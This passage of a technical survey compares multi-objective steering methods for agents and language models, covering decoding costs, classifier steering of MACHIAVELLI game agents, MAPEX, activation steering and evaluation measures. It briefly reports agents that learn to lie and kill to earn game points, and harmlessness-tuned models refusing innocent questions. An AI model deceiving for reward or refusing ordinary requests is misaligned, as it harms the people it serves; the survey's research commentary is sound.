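| GenARM | $k$ reward models | $k$, plus the base model |
| PARM and UniARM | 1 reward model | 1, plus the base model |

Memory is easier to reduce than computation. Three separate 7-billion-parameter models take about 42 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, while three low-rank adapters on a shared base model take little more than 14 gigabytes in total, including the base. Sharing doesn't reduce the computation, because each adapter still needs its own pass through the network. Running the passes in parallel on several processors saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of hardware needed.

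With three objectives, 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter base model, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one processor, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7 seconds. The proportion of added computation falls as the base model grows. One 7-billion-parameter reward model roughly doubles the computation for a 7-billion-parameter base model, but adds only about 11 per cent for a 65-billion-parameter base model.

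A practical advantage of multi-objective decoding and GenARM is that an operator can process requests with different weights in the same batch, because both methods apply the user's weights only after the networks have run. Parameter averaging needs a different merged network for each weighting.

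## Adding objectives to an agent trained for one

Combining specialists requires a specialist for each objective. Often there is only one agent, trained on a single reward, and people object to its behavior only after seeing it act. For example, an agent trained to win story games may learn to lie and kill because doing so earns points.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to correct such agents without retraining them. They use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games. Each scene offers several actions, and labels mark which ones involve deception, killing, stealing or other violations. They trained a separate agent for each of ten games, using Q-learning with game points as the only reward.

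### Mixing in a classifier's choices

The correction comes from classifiers, small language models that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled scenes from other games. For an attribute $k$ such as killing, the classifier reads the scene and an action $a$ and outputs a score $C_k(a)$, which is high if the action probably involves killing. To discourage killing, the method turns the scores into probabilities that favour low-scoring actions and mixes these with the agent's own:

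$$P_k(a) = \frac{e^{-C_k(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-C_k(b)}}, \qquad \pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_k(a)$$

The agent's probabilities $P_{\text{RL}}$ come from its Q-values in the same way, but without the minus sign. The agent plays as before when $\alpha = 0$, and the classifier alone determines its actions when $\alpha = 1$.

In a hypothetical scene, a guard blocks the way and the player has three options.

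| Action | Agent's probability | Killing score | Classifier's probability | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 0.80 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Bribe the guard | 0.15 | −2 | 0.498 | 0.32 |
| Walk away | 0.05 | −2 | 0.498 | 0.27 |

The classifier gives the first action a probability near zero, but the mixture still chooses it 40 per cent of the time. A weighted average can't lower an action's probability below $1-\alpha$ times its original value. The geometric mean from the previous section would cut the first action's probability to 11 per cent.

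The classifier also rates bribing the guard and walking away equally, although the agent has learned that one of them is worth more points. At $\alpha = 1$ the player doesn't use what the agent learned and picks almost at random among the actions that the classifier doesn't flag. In the experiments, these players earned about as many points as random play. Replacing the classifiers with the true labels raised the score only slightly, from 11.9 to 13.1, so the mixing rule seems to cause most of the loss in points, rather than the classifiers' mistakes.

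Those mistakes are still common. The classifiers catch about 90 per cent of the violations they look for, but their average F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, is only 0.24. The reported figures imply that nearly nine out of ten actions flagged as killing involve no killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious, but that caution can lose the agent points without preventing any harm.

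### Points and violations

The researchers chose the ten games to cover different violations and ran each agent ten times. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that random play scores 100. The penalty-trained agent comes from earlier work. During its training, a classifier lowered the value of harmful actions, so the agent could learn other ways to earn points.

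| Agent | Game points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Penalty-trained | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, steering removes the excess violations but also about half the points. Most of that loss occurs between the unsteered agent and $\alpha = 0.2$, where the score is 19.2. That first step accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the whole drop between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. This is probably because steering mixes the policies at every choice. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the chance that the agent's own policy makes ten choices in a row is only 11 per cent, so steering usually interrupts longer plans.

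### Is the curve a Pareto front?

Mujtaba and colleagues say that changing $\alpha$ moves the agent along the Pareto front between reward and ethical behaviour. Their own results contradict this when ethical behaviour is measured by total violations. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the steered agent scores 19.2 points with 106.0 violations, while the penalty-trained agent scores over eight points more and commits fewer violations.

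Comparing steering with the penalty-trained agent is arguably unfair, because that agent required a new training run, which steering is meant to avoid. A fairer test compares steering with a simpler use of the same finished agent, such as tossing the biased coin from the section on weights before each game to choose between the unsteered agent and random play. The table compares each setting with a coin-toss policy that earns the same points, and then with one that uses the penalty-trained agent instead.

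| $\alpha$ | Points | Violations, steered | Coin: unsteered or random | Coin: penalty-trained or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 125.3 | 102.6 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 116.6 | 101.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 112.7 | 101.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 110.2 | 101.1 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 103.6 | 100.4 |

Steering clearly beats the first coin, so it is useful to someone who has only the finished agent, but it doesn't clearly beat the second coin. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the difference is 1.2, and the steered total is an average over ten versions of the agent, each steered away from one kind of violation. The standard deviation of those ten totals is 4.0. The advantage at $\alpha = 0.8$ is larger but still within the spread.

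The researchers also steered the agent trained with the penalty. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its score fell from 27.65 to 18.3, while its violations fell only from 105.7 to 104.0. Someone who can retrain the agent would do better to use the penalty without steering.

### Cutting one kind of violation

The case for steering is much stronger when the user cares about one particular harm. Each row below covers one kind of violation and shows those committed by the agent steered away from that kind.

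| Violation | Unsteered | Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | Penalty-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 141.78 | 78.91 | 64.56 | 98.38 |
| Intending harm | 171.50 | 75.32 | 47.10 | 113.78 |
| Non-physical harm | 184.80 | 89.33 | 59.24 | 123.77 |
| Killing | 162.21 | 100.97 | 50.41 | 102.31 |

No random mix of the penalty-trained agent and random play can bring deception below 98.38, so the steered agent, at 78.91, offers a trade-off that those two don't. It still loses 12 points compared with the penalty-trained agent. The figures in the penalty-trained column all come from a single set of agents, but no single steered agent achieved all the figures in the steered column.

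The totals change much less than the targeted violations, partly because one harm can replace another. Mujtaba and colleagues find that killing and physical harm tend to rise when deception and spying fall, and vice versa. They suggest that in many scenes the alternative to a serious violation is a milder one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him.

Targeting several violations at once weakens control over each. The method averages the classifiers' probabilities, so with two targets, each has half the influence it would have alone. Targeting deception and non-physical harm together at $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced deception only to about 88. All targets count equally, so the user can't yet give killing more weight than trespassing.

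Ten games are also a small sample when results vary this much between games. The unsteered agent's killing score has a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190 across games. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and at $\alpha = 1$, most attributes fell significantly, but stealing, spying and trespassing did not. For physical harm at $\alpha = 0.5$, the significance table gives 104 where the main results give 85, and the paper does not explain the difference. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the steered agents also had fewer violations than a prompted language model, but that model was Llama 2 7B, which scored barely higher than random play, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger language-model agents.

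The same coefficient can also undo earlier training if someone reverses the sign of the classifier's scores, so it matters who may change it.

### Fitting new policies to old records

A developer who kept the training records can do more than reweight actions. MAPEX, the method from Thakar and colleagues that imitates recorded actions, fits new policies to those records without collecting new training data. It needs a specialist for each objective, so a team with only a fast robot would first have to train a stable one. With two objectives, each round goes as follows:

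1. Run the available policies, measure their return vectors and discard the dominated policies.
2. Pick a gap between two neighbours on the resulting curve at random, with wider gaps more likely.
3. Take the midpoint of the neighbours' return vectors and scale it to length one. Its entries become the target weights $\mathbf{w}$.
4. Assemble 200,000 recorded steps, drawn from each specialist's records in proportion to the weights.
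5. Create a new policy and briefly train it to copy the average of the two neighbours' actions.
6. Train it further to copy the recorded actions, with more emphasis on those that suit the target weights.
7. Add it to the available policies.

The emphasis in step 6 depends on how much better a recorded action $a$ looks than the new policy's own action in the same state. Each objective's critic $Q_i$ estimates that difference, and the method combines the estimates:

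$$A(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\bigl(Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))\bigr), \qquad \omega = \min\bigl(e^{A/\beta},\ \omega_{\max}\bigr)$$

Suppose the two neighbours are the walk and the run from the first section, with returns of (6, 8) and (10, 2). The midpoint is (8, 5), which gives weights of about 0.85 for speed and 0.53 for energy. An action that is better by 2 on speed and worse by 1 on energy has $A = 1.17$, so with $\beta = 0.5$ its emphasis is 10.3. An action that is better by 1 on speed and worse by 3 on energy has an emphasis of 0.23. The new policy copies the first action about 45 times as strongly as the second. The cap $\omega_{\max}$ is 20 on three of the five robots tested and 1 on the other two. With a cap of 1, all actions better than the new policy's own get the same emphasis, and only worse ones get less.

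Deriving weights from returns makes the method sensitive to units. If the robot's speed were measured in centimetres instead of metres, the midpoint would be (800, 5) and speed would get over 99 per cent of the weight. Its advantages would also be 100 times as large. The new policy would then be trained almost entirely for speed and might not land in the gap. The published steps include no rescaling to prevent this.

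A critic can also misjudge actions unlike those it was trained on, such as sprinting when its training records came from a cautious robot. Thakar and colleagues therefore give each specialist a critic for every objective, all trained on that specialist's own records. Developers can add critics for new objectives after the specialist is finished if they can compute the new rewards from the stored data. In tests on two robots, critics trained afterwards worked about as well as those trained alongside the specialist. The method also worked with specialists from TD3, a standard algorithm that leaves only one policy per objective.

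### Two figures for the same saving

According to the MAPEX paper's abstract, the method produces comparable Pareto fronts with 0.001 per cent of the samples that established methods use. According to the introduction, other methods use up to 1,000 times as many samples as MAPEX. The two figures can't both be right, because 0.001 per cent would mean that the other methods use 100,000 times as many.

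Both claims concern methods that start from the same specialists, and both rest on the Hopper comparison from the first section. That comparison was with MOPDERL, an evolutionary method that trains specialists and then breeds new policies from them while collecting more experience. MOPDERL needed about 100,000 samples and MAPEX needed 100, or 0.1 per cent as many. The smaller figure, 0.001 per cent, would be right only if a rival method had used 10 million samples, but the largest budget in the paper is 4 million. The abstract probably gives the fraction 0.001 as a percentage by mistake.

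Even the 1,000-fold saving excludes the steps the robot takes while its policies are tested. Step 1 runs each policy to measure its returns, and the settings specify five test episodes of up to 750 steps each. A single full-length episode exceeds 100 samples. If all 1,200 rounds in the settings test one new policy each, testing would take up to 4.5 million steps. Other methods also have to test their policies, so the comparison of training data may still be fair, but an engineer with a physical robot has to count the tests too.

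The saving matters most to a team that already has the specialists. When Thakar and colleagues trained them from scratch, each objective took 1 to 2 million steps. They gave every method the same total training budget and measured these hypervolumes, in millions, over five runs. MORL/D trains policies for many weightings and lets them share data.

| Task | MAPEX | MOPDERL | MORL/D |
|---|---|---|---|
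| Ant | 11.9 ± 1.2 | 14.6 ± 0.8 | 14.1 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper | 3.34 ± 0.29 | 3.17 ± 0.28 | 4.31 ± 0.17 |
| Swimmer | 0.178 ± 0.016 | 0.241 ± 0.029 | 0.093 ± 0.001 |
| Walker | 3.09 ± 0.22 | 3.47 ± 0.35 | 6.52 ± 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 15.5 ± 0.7 | 18.8 ± 0.05 |

MAPEX never has the best result and has the lowest on three of the five tasks. On Walker, it reaches less than half of MORL/D's hypervolume, so calling its results "comparable" is an overstatement. Its policies are also more widely spaced than MOPDERL's on every task.

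Some of this shortfall follows from the design. A policy that copies recorded actions can't discover a skill that no specialist tried. The method also assumes that good compromises lie on a continuous path between the specialists. Thakar and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with one specialist that walks and another that crawls, where a policy between the two may do neither well. They tested only pairs of objectives.

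### Pushing a language model's activations

Someone with access to a finished language model's internals can change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In the simplest version, the developer collects pairs of texts that differ in one trait, records the activations at some layer, and averages the differences to get a direction $\mathbf{v}$. During generation, the program adds a multiple of that direction:

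$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive coefficient should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it, with no change to the model's parameters.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) used such a direction to trade accuracy against the length of a model's reasoning. They had noticed that one model's shortest answers often began with "To". Forcing two models to start with that word made their answers 5.4 and 3.3 times shorter, while the models kept 60 and 68 per cent of their accuracy, respectively. They used pairs of quick and slow answers to mathematics problems to compute a direction from slow to quick reasoning. They then varied $\alpha$ in four reasoning models on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

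At the quick settings, the models scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher than when the researchers cut the reasoning short at a similar length. The slow settings brought smaller average gains in accuracy of 0.51 points at $\alpha = -2$, 1.46 at $-4$ and 1.17 at $-6$. If answers kept getting longer, as intended, then $-6$ was on average worse than $-4$ on both accuracy and length. The same coefficient changed the length by different amounts in different models, so a developer has to measure the curve for each model.

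Accuracy and length are easy to measure together, but steering a trait such as flattery or refusal may harm an ability that nobody was checking. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this harm for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he first chose the layer where steering had the most effect. He then chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Like other constraints, this limit can lead to settings that no weighting of the objectives would produce.

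Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. Seven behaviours, four models and two directions gave 56 cases at each budget.

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Kept the behaviour change | Stayed within budget | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | not given | not given | 43 |

The effect on behaviour was nearly the same on new questions, with the probability of the targeted answer changing by an average of 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 on the new questions across all the distinct settings. The settings met the limits on lost ability less reliably, especially at the strictest budget. Raj notes that his cautious test may fail settings at that budget because of sampling error rather than real damage. Picking the strongest setting that still passes also favours settings that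 passed by luck.

Abilities outside the three tests had no such protection. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The set had only 64 problems, and the fall could have been due to chance in 42 of the 56 cases, but the average was still more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests.

The push had less regular effects on free-form answers. Another language model scored flattery from 0 to 4, and the average score was 1.35 with a negative push, 2.29 with no push and 2.77 with a positive push. Pushing in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

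### The curve depends on how one pushes

The limits Raj measured, which he calls a frontier, apply only to one steering method at one layer, which he chose without considering side effects. A different method may achieve a stronger effect with fewer side effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only on that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer and preserved more of the model's general ability. So the usual practice of steering at every token often gives a worse trade-off than the same direction can achieve.

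Briefly changing a model's activations can have a lasting effect because the model uses the changed activations when it computes later tokens, and because the first words of an answer shape the rest. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one token's activation makes part of the network produce exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have produced. The proof covers only a single layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. In their tests, ordinary prompting was still competitive, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

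The size of the push is harder to choose than a weight between 0 and 1, because nothing marks the end of the safe range. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that, in one case, raising the coefficient from 3 to 5 lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coherence score from 90.3 to 11.6. Larger coefficients also didn't reliably shift the model's values further. Part of the damage may come from how the push changes the overall size of the activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that letting the activations grow modestly can make the text much more fluent under strong pushes, with little change in the intended effect.

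*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of coefficient as still largely heuristic. It suggests finding the coefficient at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a quality budget. This resembles Raj's method and has the same weakness, because the budget protects only the qualities the developer thought to measure.

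## Testing whether the setting does what it says

Researchers usually rank steering methods by hypervolume, which combines the quality of the available trade-offs and how much of the Pareto front they cover into one number. Anyone who relies on a setting also needs to know whether the agent delivers the trade-off the user asked for and whether the results hold outside the conditions and reward models used in training. Hypervolume doesn't measure either of these.

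### A reversed dial

Policies A, B and C from the section on weights have returns of (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10). Suppose a correct agent picks A at weights of (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0, 1). A reversed agent picks C, B and A at the same weights, and a stuck agent always picks B.

All three agents have a hypervolume of 42, measured from the origin. B accounts for all of it, because A and C each have zero return on one objective and so dominate no area. But the agents differ in average weighted return over the three settings, which is 8.83 for the correct agent, 2.17 for the reversed agent and 6.5 for the stuck agent.

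Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) helps a little, because the stuck agent then has a hypervolume of 56 and the other two have 63. No reference point can separate the correct agent from the reversed one, since hypervolume depends only on the set of returns, not on which weights produced them. The choice still matters in practice. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which steers a simulated humanoid, measures hypervolume from the origin of a scale that runs from 0 to 1, so a behaviour that scores zero on any objective adds nothing.

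### Measures that take the weights into account

A more direct check is the inner product used in the UniARM tests, the average weighted return over a set $W$ of tested preferences:

$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\mathbf{w}\in W}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}})$$

Language-model papers such as *PARM* (2025) use this name, while researchers who work on control agents usually call the average "expected utility". Some of them, like Xia and colleagues, credit the agent at each weight with the best policy in its whole set. This is reasonable for *C-MORL* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which stores policies with their measured returns and looks up the best one for each preference, so the user gets that policy. The same formula can be badly wrong for a policy that takes the preference as an input, and it would credit the reversed agent with 8.83. *On Preference Coverage Collapse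 from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this error by scoring the policy that the agent actually follows at each weight.

Adding an unsupported policy doesn't raise the score in either version. Policy D, with returns of (8.2, 3), raises the hypervolume from 42 to 45.6 but doesn't change the best weighted return at any weight. C-MORL's training can find policies like D because it maximises one objective while holding the others above set levels, but its lookup would never select them.

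An average can also hide poor results for an individual user. Lee and colleagues therefore report the minimum scalarized return (the lowest weighted return at any tested preference) and the preference gap (the highest weighted return minus the lowest).

Control researchers often add sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring points on the curve. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, define it as

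$$S(P) = \frac{1}{|P|-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{|P|-1}\bigl(\tilde P_i(k)-\tilde P_i(k+1)\bigr)^2$$

where $P$ is the set of non-dominated return vectors and $\tilde P_i(k)$ is the $k$-th value on objective $i$ after sorting. Lower is better.

| Measure | Better when | Correct agent | Reversed agent | Stuck agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | higher | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Sparsity | lower | 55 | 55 | undefined |
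| Best-of-set expected utility | higher | 8.83 | 8.83 | 6.5 |
| Inner product | higher | 8.83 | 2.17 | 6.5 |
| Minimum scalarized return | higher | 6.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Preference gap | lower | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

The stuck agent has the smallest preference gap, because an agent that never changes its behaviour serves everyone about equally. Lee and colleagues warn about this. The correct agent has a larger gap only because higher returns are available at the ends of the front. The minimum scalarized return is nearly the same for both agents, since it depends on a single preference, for which both pick B.

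Sparsity does not depend on the weights, and it is lower, and so better, when the outcomes are close together. An agent that offered only (7, 6) and (6.9, 6.1) would have a sparsity of 0.02, far better than the correct agent's 55. *LEMUR* (2026) therefore recommends reading sparsity together with hypervolume. In its tests, one method converged to a single policy, which left that method's sparsity undefined in three of the four environments.

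Other researchers measure the angle between the weight vector and the return vector. This assumes that returns should be proportional to weights, but maximising a weighted sum doesn't require that. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), policy A has a higher weighted return than policy B (7 against 6.7), but B scores better on this measure because its return vector is at a smaller angle to the weight vector.

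All these measures use average returns and ignore how much outcomes vary at one setting. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) measures this variation by the covariance of the rewards that a language model's answers earn under a fixed preference. Low variation means the setting gives consistent results, but it could also mean the model gives everyone much the same answer. Some of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which no setting could remove.

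### Four measures with four different winners

Which method performs best can depend on the measure. Lee and colleagues tested five methods on Reddit summaries and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum scalarized return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
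| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, Panacea the highest inner product, Bone Soups the highest minimum and Rewards-in-Context the smallest gap. Panacea also has the lowest hypervolume and minimum. Its average looks good because it scored about 2.5 on the preference it served best.

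MAESTRO came first on all four measures on the two assistant tasks, so the disagreement may come more from the summaries than from the measures. The two reward models for summaries barely conflict. Across answers from a model trained for neither objective, their scores have a rank correlation of −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. A developer can compute this correlation before training anything, and if it is near zero, a steering method may have little trade-off to control.

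### Checking each objective separately

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, propose a test aimed directly at the dial. For each objective $d$, they rank the tested weights $W^d$ and the resulting returns $V^d$, then compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho^d = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(R(W^d),\,R(V^d)\bigr)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\,\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

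In the example, the correct agent scores 1 on both objectives and the reversed agent scores −1. The stuck agent has no score because its returns don't vary.

One experiment compared two PPO agents, one that takes the weights as an input and an ordinary one that does not. Thirty copies of each were trained on three games, and the best copy was tested at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. One game is a MOBA, a team battle game in which players earn experience and destroy towers.

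| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary | Hypervolume, steerable | Expected utility, ordinary | Expected utility, steerable | Rank correlations, steerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 | 0.365 | 2.307 | 1.690 | death 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 1.021 | 1.990 | 1.971 | food −0.160, corpses −0.655, death 0.959 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.428 | 5.680 | 5.817 | combos 0.874, drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

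The agent without a dial wins on hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games, though its lead in utility on Snake is negligible. De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that the usual measures fail to detect control. They are right, but the MOBA result can also be explained more simply, because there was hardly any trade-off to steer among the agents tested. The paper rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and sets the reference point 0.1 below the worst value, so the largest possible hypervolume with three objectives is $1.1^3 = 1.331$. The agent without a dial reached 1.330, so it came close to the best recorded value on all three objectives at once, and most users would have been better off with it.

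In Snake, giving more weight to the corpse objective led to lower returns on it, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues take as a hint that the reward was badly designed. An average over the three objectives would be about 0.05 and would hide both this reversal and the setting's strong control over deaths.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect agent can have a low correlation. Suppose one policy returns (10, 10, 0) and another returns (0, 0, 10). The first is best at weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the second at (0.4, 0, 0.6), so a perfect agent's return on the first objective falls from 10 to 0 even though that objective's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Effects like this should roughly cancel over an even spread of weights, leaving a perfect agent's correlation at or above zero, so they can't explain the correlation of −0.655. A developer can avoid them by raising one weight while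 keeping the others in fixed proportion.

Ranks also don't show how much the return changes. An agent whose return rises from 7.00 to 7.01 as the weight goes from 0 to 1 could still score a perfect 1. Plotting the returns against the weight shows the size of the change, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues do this too. In Tetris, they also changed the weights halfway through a game, from combos and fast drops to rotation alone. The agent began to rotate pieces much more often after a short lag, which they attribute to its memory of earlier play.

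### Higher hypervolume with less control

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hypervolume and control can change in opposite directions. Their benchmark has 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. They measured control with an ordering score, a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over objectives. On the three largest problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, they compared an ordinary network with one that represents the links between resources and demands as a graph.

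| Problem | Hypervolume (millions), ordinary | Hypervolume (millions), graph | Ordering score, ordinary | Ordering score, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 14.2 ± 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 ± 0.6 | 14.6 ± 2.4 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 ± 1.1 | 33.7 ± 4.1 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

On problem 6c, the graph network's hypervolume was more than four times the ordinary network's. But if the rescaling is linear, the graph network's ordering score of 0.54 corresponds to a raw correlation of only 0.08, so a user couldn't expect the weights to give them much control over the outcome. They could still prefer the graph network, because even an outcome they didn't ask for might be better than the one the ordinary network delivers.

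The benchmark also reports the proportion of an agent's outcomes that none of its other outcomes dominates. The hypernetwork method from *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but its proportions on three problems with five objectives were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.22. These are especially low because domination is less likely with five objectives. On these three problems, most settings gave the user an outcome that another setting's outcome dominated.

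One cause appears in a problem where an objective gives no reward until production passes five units. At intermediate weights, a PPO agent often produced a few units and stopped, which used up resources without earning any reward. Because the reward starts abruptly at a threshold, the agent has to learn to change its behavior abruptly as the weights change smoothly.

### Rescoring with unseen reward models

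A language model's outputs can match the user's chosen setting according to its own reward models and still lack the qualities named on the labels. Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring outputs with unseen reward models. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but Rewards-in-Context's performance collapsed on both sets of assistant prompts. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce answers with particular scores, so it depends especially heavily on the reward models that assigned them.

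The test also exposed a fault in one of the training rewards. On the HH-RLHF prompts, models set to favour harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, while the unseen one penalised them. The fault affected every method, and it means the "harmless" setting partly controlled how often the model refused. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because refusing is usually the right response to its prompts. Even there, agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

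### Cost of training and use

For the harmless–helpful task on BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues report these training costs on one type of graphics processor, an A100.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Eleven separate runs | 101.94 |

Each of the eleven separate runs took 9.27 hours, as did training each of the two specialists for rewarded soups. MAESTRO's advantage over both therefore comes almost entirely from needing only one run.

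Training is only part of the cost. In the table below, $k$ is the number of objectives.

| Mechanism | Networks to train | Networks to keep in memory | Cost per decision | Access needed to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each preference | One per preference | One at a time, with the rest in storage | One pass | A choice of stored policies |
| Preference as an input | 1 | 1 | One pass | The input or prompt |
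| Parameter averaging | $k$ specialists | $k$, or 1 if the mixture is fixed | One pass | The specialists' parameters |
| Generalized policy improvement | Several policies with value estimates | All of them | Every policy's estimates for each candidate action | The value estimates |
| Multi-objective decoding | $k$ specialists | $k$ | $k$ passes | Token probabilities over a shared vocabulary |
| Guiding a frozen language model | 1 to $k$ reward models | Those plus the base model | 2 to $k+1$ passes | The base model's token probabilities |
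| Mixing in classifiers | $k$ classifiers | Those plus the agent | One agent pass, plus $k$ scores per available action | The agent's action probabilities |
| Activation steering | None | 1, plus a vector per trait | One pass | The model's activations |

Published counts of the models that parameter averaging needs don't always agree. In the UniARM paper, Xie and colleagues count one model in use, while Lee and colleagues count one model per objective in memory. Both are right, because only the merged network runs, but an operator needs all the specialist models to make a different mixture.

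### Who ran the comparisons

Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO and ran the comparison themselves. To make the comparison fairer, they repeated it with Bone Soups, MAESTRO's strongest rival, at three learning rates, and MAESTRO came out ahead each time. But the base model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, answers were limited to 128 tokens, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from reward models built on the even older GPT-2. It is unclear how the methods would rank on a current model.

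Other teams also tend to find that their own approach works best. Xie and colleagues, who developed Bone Soups, rank merging above prompting and decoding. They argue that a model struggles to learn from supervised examples how its response to a prompt containing 0.1 should differ from its response to one containing 0.2. Rewards-in-Context, which learns in this way, did worse than plain parameter averaging in Lee and colleagues' assistant tests. The argument conflicts less with MAESTRO's results than it seems to, because MAESTRO learns to follow its prompts through reinforcement learning.

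A team's ranking of other teams' methods is probably more trustworthy than its ranking of its own. Multi-objective decoding clearly beat parameter averaging in the UniARM tests, which supports the decoding developers' claim, but the Bone Soups team found it only marginally better. *GraphAllocBench* provides a similar check for control agents. Jiang and colleagues tested three published methods alongside their own baseline, and no method was best in every case.

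Tests on larger models leave out some of the methods developers most need to compare. The UniARM paper excludes parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding from its tests at 13 and 65 billion parameters because training specialist models of that size would have cost too much. Its summary chart shows the missing results as zeros, which a hurried reader could mistake for failures.

### Limits of the benchmarks

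Many robot results come from a handful of simulated tasks. Zhu and colleagues released a dataset of 1.8 million recorded trajectories, but it covers only six tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. On HalfCheetah, their method reached a hypervolume of 5.77 million, compared with 5.79 million for the policies that produced the data. Their score is already 99.7 per cent of that reference, which leaves little room for a better method to show its advantage. Matching the reference also doesn't prove that a method has reached the true Pareto front, because the reference policies come from an earlier algorithm.

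The preferences used for testing also matter. *One Policy, Many Styles* draws its 50 test preferences from the training distribution, so its scores average over preferences like those the agent was trained on. Zhu and colleagues include versions of their data with a narrow range of preferences, which lets others test an agent on preferences outside that range. Zhu and colleagues also leave out preferences they consider impossible, such as asking the Hopper only to run and never to jump, because it can't run without leaving the ground. Leaving these out is sensible for training, but a user might still choose such a setting.

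An agent may also have to work in a changed environment. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a benchmark that varies the states an agent encounters and how the environment responds to its actions. It focuses on these changes because they can move the Pareto front, while changes in what the agent observes do not.

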